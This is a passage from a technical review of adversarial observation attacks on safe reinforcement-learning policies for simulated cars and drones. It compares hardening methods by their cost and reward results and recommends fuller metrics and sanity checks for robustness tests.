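|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
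| Against maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Against maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| SA-PPOL | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| SA-PPOL with maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA-PPOL with maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

Training against the maximum-cost attack lowered the cost on Car-Circle by only a third, from 96.8 to 65.1, which is 13 times the limit of 5 that Liu and colleagues used. In their own test, policies trained this way had an average cost of 1.4 under the same attack.

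Liu and colleagues trained the policies with a perturbation size of 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone, and Fan and colleagues retested them at 0.10. If both studies measure the perturbation in the same units, the retest was twice as strong for the car and four times as strong for the drone. Even if Liu and colleagues' guarantee held perfectly, it would cover only the size used in training. Fan and colleagues also ran tests at 0.05, the car's training size, but their table of costs covers only 0.10. Because both the adversary and the size changed, we can't tell from the 65.1 which one made the difference. Running the maximum-cost search at 0.10 on the same policies would separate the two effects.

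The Drone-Run column shows a higher cost after adversarial training, but this can't establish that the training made the drone less safe, because the baseline greatly understates how vulnerable the unhardened policy is. That policy's cost under attack was 65.6, and this was one of the conditions in which random noise caused more cost than the attack. In the ablation, noise raised the policy's cost to 128.8, and the inferred constraint with access to the policy network raised it to 267.1.

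The SA-PPOL variant that trains with the maximum-cost search has the lowest cost on Car-Circle, 0.8, but it did far worse in earlier tests. Liu and colleagues attacked policies from the same training method with the maximum-cost search, at half the attack size, and the average cost was 91.1. The cost-maximizing adversary probably found a weakness that the inferred constraint missed, although the two studies may have used different trained policies, since Liu and colleagues average over five seeds. Fan and colleagues' own attack also raised the cost to 7.5, above the limit, once it had access to the policy network.

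Regularization also reduced performance. On Drone-Run, the regularized policy earned a reward of 553 without disturbances, compared with 1,137 for the unhardened drone. In some tasks, a wider buffer seems to protect the policy with less loss of reward. Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward than the PPO policy. They had no cost under attacks of up to 0.10 and a cost of 29 to 68 at 0.20, compared with 257 for the PPO policy.

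### What a test should report

Results that give total cost should also include at least the cost per step, the episode length and the share of episodes that ended early. The cost per step can also mislead on its own. A drone that breaks the constraint once and crashes at step 5 has a cost per step of 0.2, the same as one that spends 60 of 300 steps outside its region, so the episode length is needed to tell them apart.

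The rate also can't distinguish many short violations from one long one. Eckel and colleagues therefore propose measuring the longest unbroken run of costly steps as a fraction of episode length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average over batches. On a task where a robot circles inside a restricted region, 17% of one Lagrangian learner's training steps were costly, against 33% of another's. But in the middle third of training, the first did worse on the new measure, 0.77 against 0.26, because it stayed in violation for longer. These results come from three seeds. Eckel and colleagues designed the measure for training, but it would suit attacks equally well.

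Reward is worth reporting because it sometimes reveals a violation, but it can also stay high or rise when violations increase. On MetaDrive, the average reward under attack was 246.7 to 255.8, compared with 256.5 without an attack, while the average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9. On Drone-Run, larger perturbations raised reward from 829 to 964 and cost from 8.7 to 256, so an operator who watched only task performance would have seen an improvement.

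No single adversary was the strongest everywhere, so a test needs several. The highest cost among them, rather than the average, comes closest to the true worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* takes a similar approach for reward, judging a policy by the strongest of hundreds of trained adversaries. However, picking the highest of many noisy averages exaggerates the damage, so testers should rerun the strongest adversary against the policy in new episodes.

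Some checks can expose a failed search without any knowledge of the true worst case:

- Random noise of the same size should not cause more cost than the adversary.
- Total cost should not fall when the perturbation size grows.
- The critic's prediction should differ noticeably between the true reading and the false one. If it doesn't, a low cost under attack says almost nothing about the policy.
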